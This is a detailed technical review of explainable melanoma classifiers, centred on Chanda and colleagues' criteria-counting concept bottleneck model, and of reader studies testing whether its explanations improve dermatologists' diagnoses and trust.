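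Counting criteria also discards the network's confidence in each one. Suppose the threshold t is 0.5, and the network gives thick lines a score of 0.81, grey patterns 0.56 and every other criterion less than 0.2. The count is two, so the diagnosis is melanoma. If part of the grey came from a hair, and removing the hair lowered that score to 0.44, the diagnosis would change to nevus. A lesion with one criterion at 0.99 and the other nine at 0.49 would also be classified as a nevus, however suspicious it looked overall.

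### How the network learned the criteria

Chanda and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on all the biopsy-confirmed melanomas and nevi in HAM10000, a total of 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions. Fourteen dermatologists chose the criteria that explained each diagnosis and marked the region where they saw each one. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the other 13 annotated between 200 and 300 lesions each, so that at least two people saw every lesion.

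A criterion counted as present if any of a lesion's annotators had chosen it. This can raise the number of criteria above what any one annotator found, which matters for a rule based on counting. For example, if two dermatologists each chose one melanoma criterion, but different ones, the training image was labelled with two.

The network is a ResNet50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, with starting weights from training on everyday photographs. Further training minimised a loss with two parts:

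L = L_C + 10 × L_A

The first part, L_C, is the usual error between the predicted and the annotated criteria. The second, L_A, is the mismatch between the network's Grad-CAM heat map for a criterion and the region that the dermatologists drew. For one criterion in one image, the mismatch is

1 − 2AH / (A + H)

where A is the heat map, H is the drawn region and AH is their overlap. If the map and the region each cover 100 pixels and share 60 of them, the mismatch is 1 − 120/200 = 0.4, which adds 4.0 to the loss for that criterion. By comparison, a completely undecided prediction (a score of 0.5) adds about 0.7 through L_C. The network therefore had a strong incentive to produce heat maps that resembled the dermatologists' drawings. When a criterion is absent, the drawn region is empty and the fraction is 0 whatever the heat map looks like, so the formula as printed guides the map only for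 criteria that are present.

### Accuracy and agreement with clinicians

On a test set of 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for a ResNet50 that Chanda and colleagues trained on the diagnoses alone. An ensemble of many networks, based on the winning entry in a 2020 competition, reached 81.5%. When other networks replaced the ResNet50, the version with criteria did better than the version trained on diagnoses alone for six of eight architectures.

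Chanda and colleagues say that they "refute the widely accepted notion" of a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but their results are too imprecise to support that claim. The 95% confidence interval for their classifier runs from 75.6% to 86.3%, and a test set of 200 lesions is small enough that a loss of several percentage points could easily go undetected. The results do make a large loss unlikely, at least for images from the same source.

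Agreement on the criteria was much lower than agreement on the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues measured it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of criteria that two lists share, divided by the combined length of the lists. If a dermatologist names grey patterns and black dots, and the classifier outputs grey patterns, white lines and thick lines, the coefficient is 2/5, or 0.4. The mean overlap was 0.27 between the classifier and clinicians, and 0.28 between pairs of clinicians who looked at the same image.

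These results suggest that the classifier agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well, so the paper's description of strong alignment seems too generous. Many of these lesions may have no single correct list of criteria, in which case a classifier's list can only be one defensible description among several.

Overlap also varied widely with the diagnoses. It was 0.46 when the clinician and the classifier both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when they both diagnosed a nevus. Together with the overall mean, these figures imply an overlap close to zero for the 218 cases in which the diagnoses differed. This is expected because the list assigns each criterion to one diagnosis or the other, so the overlap score partly measures agreement on the diagnosis.

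### What the count guarantees

The classifier bases its diagnosis only on the criteria it detected, so a line of ink can change the diagnosis only by changing which criteria it detects. Anyone who has the full list of these criteria can repeat the calculation. A dermatologist who sees no grey patterns in the lesion can remove them from the list and recount. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) treats such corrections as a main practical benefit of concept bottleneck models. A clinician who disagrees with a heat map has no equivalent way to correct the diagnosis.

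The guarantee is weaker for nevi. The rule counts only melanoma criteria, so the classifier diagnoses a nevus whenever it detects fewer than two of them, whether or not it detects any nevus criteria. An explanation such as "only one pattern and only one colour" may be true of the lesion, but by the published rule it isn't the reason for the output. A faithful explanation would be that the network found fewer than two melanoma criteria.

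The display can also omit part of the calculation. According to the methods section, participants in the reader study saw each criterion with a calibrated score above 0.7 or, if there was none, the criterion with the highest score. The classifier could therefore diagnose melanoma from two criteria scored 0.65 and 0.60 while the screen showed only one of them. The group's later paper, however, describes the display as including low-confidence criteria. In the published *Peer Review File*, Chanda and colleagues defend 0.7 as a reasonable rule of thumb. The threshold came from their group's earlier work with uncalibrated scores.

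The count also does not explain why the network marked a criterion as present. That step remains opaque, as in any concept bottleneck model, and grey patterns that the network inferred from a hair would count as much as real ones.

### Labels from people who knew the diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues told the annotators whether each lesion was a melanoma or a nevus, so that no images would be lost to misdiagnosis, and asked them to explain the diagnosis. The labels are therefore justifications written with hindsight. A dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma will probably look harder for a second criterion, and may label a faint grey area as a grey pattern when they would have ignored it in a nevus.

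A network trained on such labels can learn to do the same. If annotators marked ambiguous grey areas only in melanomas, the network would predict the label "grey patterns" most accurately by checking whether the rest of the lesion looks like a melanoma. An overall diagnosis would then be hidden in the criterion, and the count would include it as if it were a separate observation.

The clearest case is the nevus criterion "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma. The term presupposes the diagnosis and doesn't name a structure that someone can point to in an image. One annotator chose it for the majority of nevus images, presumably the one who annotated the full set, since nobody else saw more than 300 lesions. Because one vote was enough, it became a label for most nevi and then the classifier's most common explanation for them. Many participants in the reader study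 disagreed with it. The count ignores nevus criteria, so the label probably did little direct harm to the diagnoses, but it gave clinicians an explanation with almost no information.

### When the heat map is part of the training

Chanda and colleagues offer the heat maps as evidence that their classifier relies on the right parts of the image. The overlap between the regions the classifier highlighted and those clinicians drew was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the plain network. Average heat was 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the plain network. The researchers conclude that the plain network had learned false associations significantly more often.

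But the training penalised heat maps that didn't match dermatologists' drawings of lesion features. A good match on new images shows that this training worked. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier uses the features it names, because the map is no longer an independent check. The plain network had no such training, so comparing the two also can't show which one depends more on false cues.

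The training affects the classifier as well as the map, since Grad-CAM calculates the map from the network's internal values. It may therefore have removed some of the classifier's reliance on the lesion's surroundings. However, each position in the last layer of a ResNet50 combines information from a wide area of the image, so the map can highlight the middle of a lesion even if ink at its edge influenced the classifier.

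Chanda and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly, by scrambling the pixels that the map marked as important and measuring how far the output score changed. A large change shows that the region affected the score. It doesn't show which feature of the region did, so it can't confirm that the network relied on the criterion named in the explanation.

### The 2025 redesign

Training only on annotated images limited how well the classifier generalised. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the classifier's design so that it could also learn from unannotated images. They added 1,654 biopsied lesions from several clinics to the 1,981 from HAM10000.

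The new network has two output layers, or heads, that use the same internal features. One predicts the diagnosis and the other the criteria. An image without annotations trains only the diagnosis head and the layers beneath it. An annotated image also adds the error in the predicted criteria and the heat-map mismatch from 2024 to the training loss.

| | 2024 classifier | 2025 classifier |
|---|---|---|
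| Training images | Annotated only | Annotated and unannotated |
| Source of the diagnosis | Count of melanoma criteria | Separate diagnosis head |
| Effect of striking off a criterion | Can change the diagnosis | None (inferred from the design) |
| Explanation shown to clinicians | Criteria above 0.7, or the highest-scoring one | The most confident one |

The published description of the new classifier contains no step that computes the diagnosis from the criteria. The listed criteria therefore no longer determine the diagnosis, although this is an inference from the methods and not a statement in the paper. The diagnosis head could give a score of 0.9 for melanoma while the criteria head detected no melanoma criteria. Training both heads on the same images will make such contradictions uncommon, but the design doesn't exclude them.

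The criteria are still more closely connected to the diagnosis than MelanomaNet's ABCDE measurements are, because both heads use the same features, which the criteria helped shape. But the explanation is now a second prediction about the lesion, so it can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis. Counting the criteria had ruled this out for the last step, from criteria to diagnosis. The reader study in the next section, which found more accurate diagnoses with explanations, used this version.

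### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that are interpretable in themselves, not on opaque models with explanations added afterwards. One of her reasons is that an explanation added later can misdescribe the model. For example, the border rule matched a classifier on 96% of images but did not show that the classifier was using ink. This kind of error can't occur when the rule is itself the model.

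Rudin's other objection, as Chanda and colleagues summarise it, is that users have to interpret the explanation themselves. If a heat map highlights the lower left of a lesion, a dermatologist who finds irregular streaks there may assume that the classifier responded to them. But the map shows only the location, and the classifier may have responded to a pen mark in the same area. People tend to choose the interpretation that confirms their expectations. If the area contains nothing of diagnostic interest, the dermatologist does not know how to interpret the output.

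Few skin cancer researchers had followed Rudin's advice. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which 27 of 29 studies of dermoscopic images used explanations added after training. They attribute this to the need for annotated images and to a widespread belief that interpretable models are less accurate.

The 2024 design only partly closes Rudin's gap, although Chanda and colleagues say in their replies to the reviewers that it does close it, because it names a feature as well as marking a region. A melanoma diagnosis now has an exact explanation, which is that the network detected two named criteria. But the explanation for a criterion such as grey patterns is still a Grad-CAM region whose relevance the dermatologist must interpret. The remaining gap is smaller and easier for a dermatologist to deal with, because checking for grey patterns is easier than checking for a reason to suspect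 melanoma.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretable model also can't use patterns that people haven't noticed. They discuss an argument by Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) that thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals, can establish whether a model is reliable without the problems that explanations bring. However, testing can show that a classifier is right about 80% of the time, but not whether it is right about a particular lesion. A list of criteria gives the dermatologist something to check in that lesion, provided that the list determined the classifier's output.

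### Concept leakage

The 2024 classifier belongs to the family of concept bottleneck models. In the notation of Skirzyński and colleagues, such a model has a detector gₖ for each concept k, which turns the image x into a score, and a final function h, which turns the concepts into a diagnosis:

diagnosis = h(g₁(x), g₂(x), …, gₘ(x))

In Chanda and colleagues' classifier, the concepts are the criteria and h counts them. Many other models learn h from data and give it the raw scores. This can lead to concept leakage, where the scores carry information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to the concepts they are named after.

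A melanoma and a nevus might both have irregular streaks. During training, the network could reduce its diagnostic error by scoring the streaks 0.93 in the melanoma and 0.71 in the nevus, while the final function learns to treat a streak score above 0.85 as a sign of melanoma. The screen would correctly show "irregular streaks: present" for both lesions, but the diagnoses would differ because of the extra 0.22, which may reflect the colour of the lesion or a ruler beside it.

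The 2024 classifier converts its scores to yes or no before the last step, which stops information about the diagnosis from leaking through the exact scores. That information can still leak if it affects whether a criterion crosses the threshold, which is more likely when the people labelling the criteria already knew the diagnosis. Correcting a model's concepts can help reveal leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues measure how much a model's accuracy improves after people make such corrections. If the corrections made the diagnoses worse, the last step was probably relying on something else in the scores.

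*A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses whole maps as the intermediate layer, such as the outline of the lesion or the location of its pigment network. These keep spatial detail that a yes-or-no criterion loses. A model that handles both text and images selects three tools to produce the maps, and another neural network combines them into a diagnosis. For distinguishing malignant from benign lesions, the system scored 77.5 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, close to the 78.4 of an ordinary network. But no clinician could repeat the last step by hand, and a map of the pigment network also reveals the lesion's size, shape and position, so it passes on more than the feature it is meant to show. Liu and colleagues can remove one tool at a time to see how much it matters, which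 helps, but much less than a rule that someone can recalculate.

### How reliable the predicted criteria are

A concept bottleneck model's diagnosis depends on how accurately the model identifies the criteria. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused the 3,611 images from 2024, with the seven general melanoma criteria and the same rule of diagnosing melanoma when two or more are present. They compared their own model with several others, including the one by Chanda and colleagues. Their model and Chanda's both had an average F1 score of 63% for the criteria. F1 combines the share of reported criteria that are correct with the share of annotated criteria that the model finds. If the two shares were equal, more than a third of the criteria the models reported would not be in the annotations.

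Errors like these matter a great deal when two criteria are enough for a diagnosis of melanoma, because a nevus with one genuine criterion needs only one false detection to be misclassified. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) similarly notes that some models find most of the annotated concepts but also detect many false ones, which confuse the diagnosis. The paper's model, UniCon, reached an AUC of 0.910 for the criteria in Derm7pt, a public dataset annotated with the signs of the 7-point checklist. AUC is the probability that a random image with the criterion scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance.

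High accuracy on one dataset can't confirm that genuine evidence drives the diagnosis, because a detector that used a shortcut would also score well wherever the shortcut was present. The paper nevertheless takes this accuracy as confirmation. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a bottleneck model on Derm7pt, and its AUC for the criteria averaged 0.849. On 200 images from another centre, its AUC was still between 0.84 and 0.92 for streaks, regression structures and the blue-whitish veil, but it fell to 0.58, barely better than guessing, for telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one. Experts at the two centres may also have drawn the line between typical and atypical differently. Even so, a clinician at the second centre couldn't have relied on the model to identify an atypical network,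 which is one of the checklist's three major criteria.

Fang and colleagues say that existing bottleneck models don't check whether a predicted concept corresponds to the right visual evidence. To address this, they build the bottleneck on an image generator. An encoder converts the lesion image into the generator's internal code, and the model predicts the criteria from that code. To locate a criterion, the program changes the code in small steps so that the criterion becomes stronger or weaker, generates a new picture at each step, and marks the pixels that change early and consistently.

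This method requires no drawn regions, and its map shows what the model associates with the criterion. If strengthening "grey patterns" added a hair, the error would be visible. So far the only evidence is example images, in which the new maps look finer than those of other models. Fang and colleagues attribute the 2024 classifier's relatively good maps to its training on drawn regions, which again makes those maps hard to use as independent evidence.

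### Identical criteria, different diagnoses

Even if every criterion were detected perfectly, the criteria would not always determine the diagnosis. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021) describes Derm7pt as a database for testing computer predictions of the 7-point checklist. It contains 1,011 cases, according to *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020). Experts recorded all seven criteria for each case, and these seven entries form its profile. The dataset has 305 different profiles. Fifty of them occur with more than one diagnosis, and these 50 cover 306 images, or 30.3% of the total.

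A rule that uses only the profile gives the same output for every image with that profile, so if a melanoma and a nevus have identical profiles, the rule will get one of them wrong. A better network or longer training can't fix this, because the seven criteria, as the experts recorded them, don't contain the information that separates the two lesions.

The best possible rule chooses the most common diagnosis for each profile, so it gets only some of the 30.3% of images with conflicting profiles wrong. Suppose that the task is to separate melanomas from everything else, and that all 50 conflicting profiles include both melanomas and other lesions. The rule then makes at least one error per profile, or 50 in total, and at most it gets half the images in these profiles wrong, or 153. The highest accuracy that any rule could reach on the dataset would therefore be between 84.9% (858 of 1,011)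 and 95.1% (961 of 1,011). If some of the conflicts are between two benign diagnoses, the ceiling for detecting melanoma is higher.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. A rule would have to label every image with a mixed profile as melanoma to catch all the melanomas, and at least 50 of those images show benign lesions. The rule with the highest overall accuracy would have to miss the melanomas in any profile where benign lesions outnumber them.

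The ceiling for practical rules is the same or lower. Seven yes-or-no criteria allow only 128 combinations, so the 305 profiles must include finer distinctions, such as whether a pigment network is absent, typical or atypical. Merging these into "present" and "absent" can create new conflicts but can't resolve old ones. The checklist merges still more profiles by reducing each one to a total between 0 and 10. The small dataset also makes the criteria look better than they are. The 255 profiles without a conflict cover 705 images, fewer than three each on average, and a profile that occurs only once can't conflict with anything, so more cases would probably reveal more conflicts.

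Some of the conflicts may come from the annotations. Skirzyński and colleagues list Derm7pt's concepts as subjective, and a second expert might have given two of these lesions different profiles. Other conflicts may reflect information missing from the checklist, such as the patient's age or a change in the lesion since the last visit. The figures apply to Derm7pt and its seven criteria, so they don't set an upper limit for the list that Chanda and colleagues used, but the same reasoning applies to their count of two.

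The ceiling, which applies to rules that use the experts' labels, also provides a check for leakage. A bottleneck model that exceeded it across the whole of Derm7pt would have to be using information beyond those labels, such as small differences between scores or mistakes about the criteria that correlated with the diagnosis. Its higher accuracy might be real and useful, but the seven criteria shown on the screen could not fully explain it.

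## Whether explanations improved dermatologists' diagnoses

Chanda and colleagues tested both of their classifiers in reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images with different kinds of support. Chanda's team knew of only one earlier large reader study of explanations in dermoscopy, and its participants had mostly ignored the explanations. In their review of skin-cancer classifiers, Allen and colleagues found eight papers on how people interact with explanations. Only one of these, Chanda's 2024 study, reported that explanations tailored to clinicians increased trust.

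### The 2024 study

Clinicians diagnosed the same lesions three times between July and December 2022. They had no support in the first round, saw the classifier's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its criteria and the outlined regions in the third. Each clinician saw 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, plus an unannounced repeat of one. Of the 116 who finished, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were residents and one was a nurse consultant.

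The clinicians' mean balanced accuracy was 66.2% without support, 72.3% with predictions, and 73.2% with both predictions and explanations. The first increase was highly significant, but the second was not significant (P = 0.34). If explanations had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in three. Accuracy rose for 52 clinicians when they saw explanations, fell for 34 and stayed the same for 30.

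These figures measure whether clinicians named the lesion correctly, which can differ from whether they would have treated the patient correctly. Clinicians could answer "nevus (leave in)", "nevus (excise)" or "melanoma", and the analysis counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. Choosing "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma was therefore counted as wrong, even though the patient would have had the lesion removed.

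Chanda and colleagues put more emphasis on two other results. When clinicians saw explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.25% and their trust in the classifier's diagnoses by 17.52%. Both increases were significant, but smaller than these percentages suggest. Clinicians rated both from 1 to 10, and judging by the averages in the paper, mean confidence rose from 7.5 to 7.8 and mean trust from 6.7 to 7.0, or about 3.5% each. The larger percentages appear to come from averaging the percentage changes for individual images. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another from 4 to 2 (down 50%), the average change is an increase of 25%, although the mean rating hasn't changed.

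Trust depended much more on whether the classifier agreed with the clinician, averaging 7.55 when their diagnoses matched and 4.8 when they didn't. When both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians also trusted the classifier slightly more if its criteria overlapped with those they had chosen in the first round (a correlation of 0.23). But the classifier's certainty made no difference. In the third round, clinicians saw whether the evidence for each criterion was strong or weak, and mean trust was 6.95 when the evidence for at least one criterion was strong and 6.96 when it wasn't. Clinicians seem to have judged the classifier largely by their own opinion of the lesion, which doesn't help them catch errors when both are wrong.

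Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only predictions, and their accuracy fell the most when they saw explanations. Chanda and colleagues think that people who already know the criteria benefit more from seeing them. That is plausible, but chance could also contribute to the drop, because a group that happens to do unusually well in one round will tend to do less well in the next.

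It is unclear who benefits most from explanations. The 2025 study found no correlation between years of experience and the gain from explanations. By contrast, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which annotations on the images made internal and emergency medicine physicians more accurate but did not significantly benefit radiologists.

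### The 2025 eye-tracking study

The second study ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and had only two rounds, one with predictions alone and one with predictions and explanations. This time each explanation contained only the criterion with the classifier's highest confidence. Webcams tracked the eyes of 51 dermatologists, and another 25 wore a dedicated eye-tracking device.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
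|---|---|---|
| Readers | 116 | 76 |
| Lesions per reader | 14 | 16 |
| Different lesions in total | 196 | 48 |
| Classifier's own balanced accuracy | 81% | 86.5% |
| Readers without support | 66.2% | Not tested |
| Readers with predictions | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Readers with predictions and explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Readers better / worse / unchanged with explanations | 52 / 34 / 30 | 34 / 20 / 22 |
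| P value for the effect of explanations | 0.34 | 0.013 |

The gain of 2.8 percentage points in 2025 was statistically significant. It was 3.2 points in the webcam group (P = 0.018) and 2.3 points in the device group (P = 0.31). These two results are consistent, because the gains were similar and the device group's 25 readers were too few to detect a gain of that size reliably. But the effect was not confirmed in the device group, which was the more controlled setting.

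Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why explanations helped in 2025 but not significantly in 2024. In 2025, readers had only one task because they no longer rated their confidence and trust. The classifier was also more accurate. Finally, readers saw a single explanation instead of several, which was less confusing and more likely to be correct. It is unclear how much this last change mattered, because the two papers differ on whether the 2024 display included low-confidence criteria.

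The two studies may not conflict, because a true gain of one or two points would be compatible with both. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the P values, runs from about −1 to 3 points in the 2024 study and from about 0.6 to 5 points in the 2025 study.

### What the eye tracking showed

A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one point. Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the classifier, with or without explanations:

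| | Agreed with the classifier | Disagreed with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Predictions and explanations | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Chanda and colleagues interpret the additional fixations as greater mental effort, perhaps because dermatologists re-examine a lesion when they disagree with the classifier. A difficult lesion could also cause both the disagreement and the longer search. The explanations may also have added fixations because they put more on the screen to look at. The main results don't separate fixations on the explanation from fixations on the lesion, so they can't show how much dermatologists used the explanations.

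Chanda and colleagues used eye tracking to compare how dermatologists looked at images in the two rounds when the classifier's prediction was wrong, and found no significant difference. One might expect a difference if explanations helped dermatologists catch the classifier's errors, but the eye tracking showed no sign of closer scrutiny. This doesn't rule out a benefit, since a dermatologist could recognise a bad explanation at a glance.

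More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, with a correlation of −0.44 in the first round and −0.31 in the second. This is consistent with earlier research on how experts search images.

### A gain of half an image

Each reader diagnosed eight melanomas and eight nevi, so one more correct diagnosis raises a reader's balanced accuracy by 6.25 points. A gain of 2.8 points is therefore slightly less than half an image per reader, or about 34 more correct diagnoses out of 1,216. Several things other than the explanations could cause an effect of that size.

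In both studies, readers saw the explanations in the last round. Every round used the same images in the same order, with at least two weeks between rounds (three weeks on average in the 2025 study). By the last round, readers had already practised on these lesions and seen the classifier's diagnosis of each one. Seeing the same advice again might be enough to persuade some readers who had rejected it the first time. Chanda and colleagues could have controlled for this by giving half the readers explanations first, or by having another group see predictions alone in both rounds.

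Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have influenced the second, and that readers may have been more diligent in one round than the other. They consider a memory effect unlikely, citing radiology research that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. Skin lesions may be easier or harder to remember than radiology images, and readers could get better at the task even if they didn't remember individual images.

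The same problem affects the increase from 66.2% to 72.3% in 2024, but that result has more support. The increase was much larger, and all nine studies that Allen and colleagues reviewed found that dermatologists were more accurate with a classifier's help.

The small number of images is a separate weakness. The 76 readers in the 2025 study were divided among three sets of 16 images, so about 25 people saw each lesion. If all 25 had corrected a wrong diagnosis after seeing the explanation for a single melanoma, that image would account for most of the 34 additional correct answers. The significance test compares readers, so it indicates whether other dermatologists would probably improve on these 48 images, but it is much weaker evidence that dermatologists would improve on other images.

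The images also differed from a clinic's usual cases. Half showed melanomas, and all the lesions had been suspicious enough to biopsy. The dermatologists had no information about the patients. Chanda and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply where most lesions are clearly benign, and they call for prospective studies in clinics.

### When more trust helps

Trust in a classifier is useful only if clinicians trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers call this calibrated trust. Its effect on diagnosis is easy to write down when there are only two possible answers. Let p be the share of predictions that are correct, a the share of correct predictions that a clinician accepts, and w the share of wrong predictions that the clinician accepts. The clinician is right after accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one, so

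accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Explanations improve accuracy only if the gain from accepting more correct predictions outweighs the loss from accepting more wrong ones.

In a 2024 study, clinicians' agreement with the classifier rose from 77.1% to 79.5% when they saw explanations. Their agreement with its wrong predictions rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not significant, and the estimate is imprecise because each clinician saw only about three wrong predictions. If the classifier was right on 81% of the images, agreement with correct predictions rose from about 80% to 82%. In every 100 diagnoses, clinicians would then have accepted about 1.5 more correct predictions and 0.9 more wrong ones, so most of the benefit of greater agreement would have been lost.

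The 2025 paper doesn't report how often dermatologists agreed with wrong predictions, but this can be estimated for the device group. Those 25 dermatologists agreed with the classifier in 342 of 400 cases without explanations and in 355 with them. Based on their accuracy in each round, about 11 of the 13 additional agreements were with correct predictions and 2 were with wrong ones. This is a better ratio than in 2024, but the numbers are far too small to show that the new explanations helped dermatologists tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

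Deference alone can also raise accuracy. A clinician who copied every prediction in the 2024 study would have scored about 81%, compared with the 73.2% that clinicians achieved with explanations. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy in a reader study just by making clinicians defer more, as long as the classifier was more accurate than they were. The benefit would disappear wherever the classifier lost that advantage. The 2025 classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% to 76.9% on images from a clinic whose patients were not in its training data.

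How much a dermatologist should trust a prediction also depends on how common melanoma is. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 86.5% and half the lesions are melanomas, 86.5% of its melanoma diagnoses are correct. In a clinic with 20 melanomas among 1,000 lesions, the same classifier would flag about 17 melanomas and 132 benign lesions, so only about 12% of these diagnoses would be correct. Each of the 132 false alarms could come with a list of plausible criteria. A dermatologist who had learned to trust the classifier on images like those in the reader studies would trust it far too much in this clinic.

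### Wrong advice with explanations

Researchers can study overreliance more directly by deliberately showing people incorrect advice. In dermatology, Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation, including text written by large language models, among lay participants and primary care physicians. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), the lay participants showed more automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

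Specialists may be even more cautious. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on the advice overall, but more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. Calibrated trust requires this pattern, although people who rely little on advice gain little from it when it is right. Neither result establishes that explanations help dermatologists reject a wrong prediction.

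The clearest experiment on that point comes from outside dermatology. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased predictions with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites an 11.3% drop from biased predictions, apparently in the same study but without explanations. If so, explanations prevented only a small part of the harm.

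Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar result for chemotherapy prescriptions. The 41 practitioners in that study accepted recommendations more readily when they came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews by the same team, some clinicians skipped the explanations, while others used them only to confirm what they already thought. Clinicians who use a list of criteria only for confirmation will find it most convincing when it supports their own wrong diagnosis.

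Wrong advice can strongly influence clinicians' diagnoses. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right to build credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors would occur in practice.

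Trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In the primary-care vignettes of *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, participants, mostly from nursing, trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The modest rise in trust in Chanda's 2024 study therefore can't show whether clinicians would make better decisions about when to follow the classifier.

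Dermatologists might also respond differently to the two kinds of error. In a survey cited by *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if AI called it malignant, while 73% said a benign result would not make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they suspected was malignant. If they behaved as they said, wrong advice would lead to unnecessary biopsies more often than to missed melanomas. However, these are stated intentions about lesions on which the doctors had already formed an opinion.

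In the 2025 reader study, the prediction appeared at the same time as the image, so dermatologists could not make an independent diagnosis first in that round. Some experienced clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* said they consult AI only after making an initial decision, to avoid losing their skills. But some newer melanographers, who identify suspicious lesions and refer them to dermatologists, regularly relied on the AI's output as an expert guide because they were anxious about missing a melanoma.

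### Validation or explanation

Some researchers, including Ghassemi and colleagues, prefer thorough testing to explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) presents the related view that clinicians care more about whether information comes from a trustworthy, well-tested source than about how the source produced it. It also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. More recently, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that explanation methods can add their own uncertainty because they may be unstable or may not match the model's logic.

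Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is important, but reply that clinicians also need to understand a system's output to develop justified trust in it, and that this is crucial for improving their diagnoses.

Their own experiments tested the prediction in the last part of the reply. In the 2024 study, clinicians trusted the classifier more but did not become significantly more accurate. The 2025 result is more favourable, but its cause is uncertain because of the order of the rounds. Neither study showed that explanations made clinicians' trust more justified. That would require clinicians to accept fewer wrong predictions, or more correct ones without a matching increase in errors.

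The better argument for explanations is still that validation measures only average performance, while a list of criteria gives a dermatologist something to check in a particular lesion. But such a list could not have revealed the 2025 classifier's drop in accuracy on outside images, because a dermatologist looking at one lesion cannot see how often the classifier fails on others. Classifiers therefore need validation whether or not they come with explanations. So far there is much less evidence that explanations protect against errors in individual cases well enough to justify relying on them.

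### Sketches for non-specialists

People without medical training may need more help with explanations than dermatologists do, since a term such as "pigment network" means little to them. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that draws its explanation instead of putting it in words. It marks a photograph of a lesion with a few curved strokes meant to bring out asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and large diameter.

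The program predicts these four ABCD features and computes a diagnosis from them, as in a concept bottleneck model. Its training labels came from simple measurements of the image, not from dermatologists. Grad-CAM then estimates which areas mattered for each feature. Another network turns the photograph into a detailed line drawing, and the program places the sketch's strokes where those lines overlap the important areas. Finally, it adjusts the strokes, keeping the curves smooth, until the sketch resembles the photograph according to a general-purpose image model.

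Zhang and colleagues tested the sketches on ten people with no clinical background. After a short tutorial, each participant looked at 15 to 20 lesions with one of five kinds of overlay, including heat maps, plain outlines and the new sketches, and explained their reasoning aloud. Participants found heat maps less helpful than line drawings because the blurred colours hid the border. Some said the sketches drew their attention to asymmetry or an irregular edge, although one found the lines more complex than a plain outline and slower to understand.

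Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the sketches better supported diagnosis by laypeople, but their skin study didn't measure whether anyone's diagnoses were correct. They ran a larger timed experiment with 176 participants on facial expressions, which most people can already recognise. They left out a similar test for skin lesions because it would have required substantial training.

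The sketches also don't directly show how the network reached its diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues call them plausible rationalisations because the drawing steps go beyond the original prediction model. For faces, the program adjusts the strokes to match the predicted expression, but it skips this step for skin lesions because the image model hadn't been trained on medical images. The diagnosis therefore affects the drawing only through the areas Grad-CAM selects.

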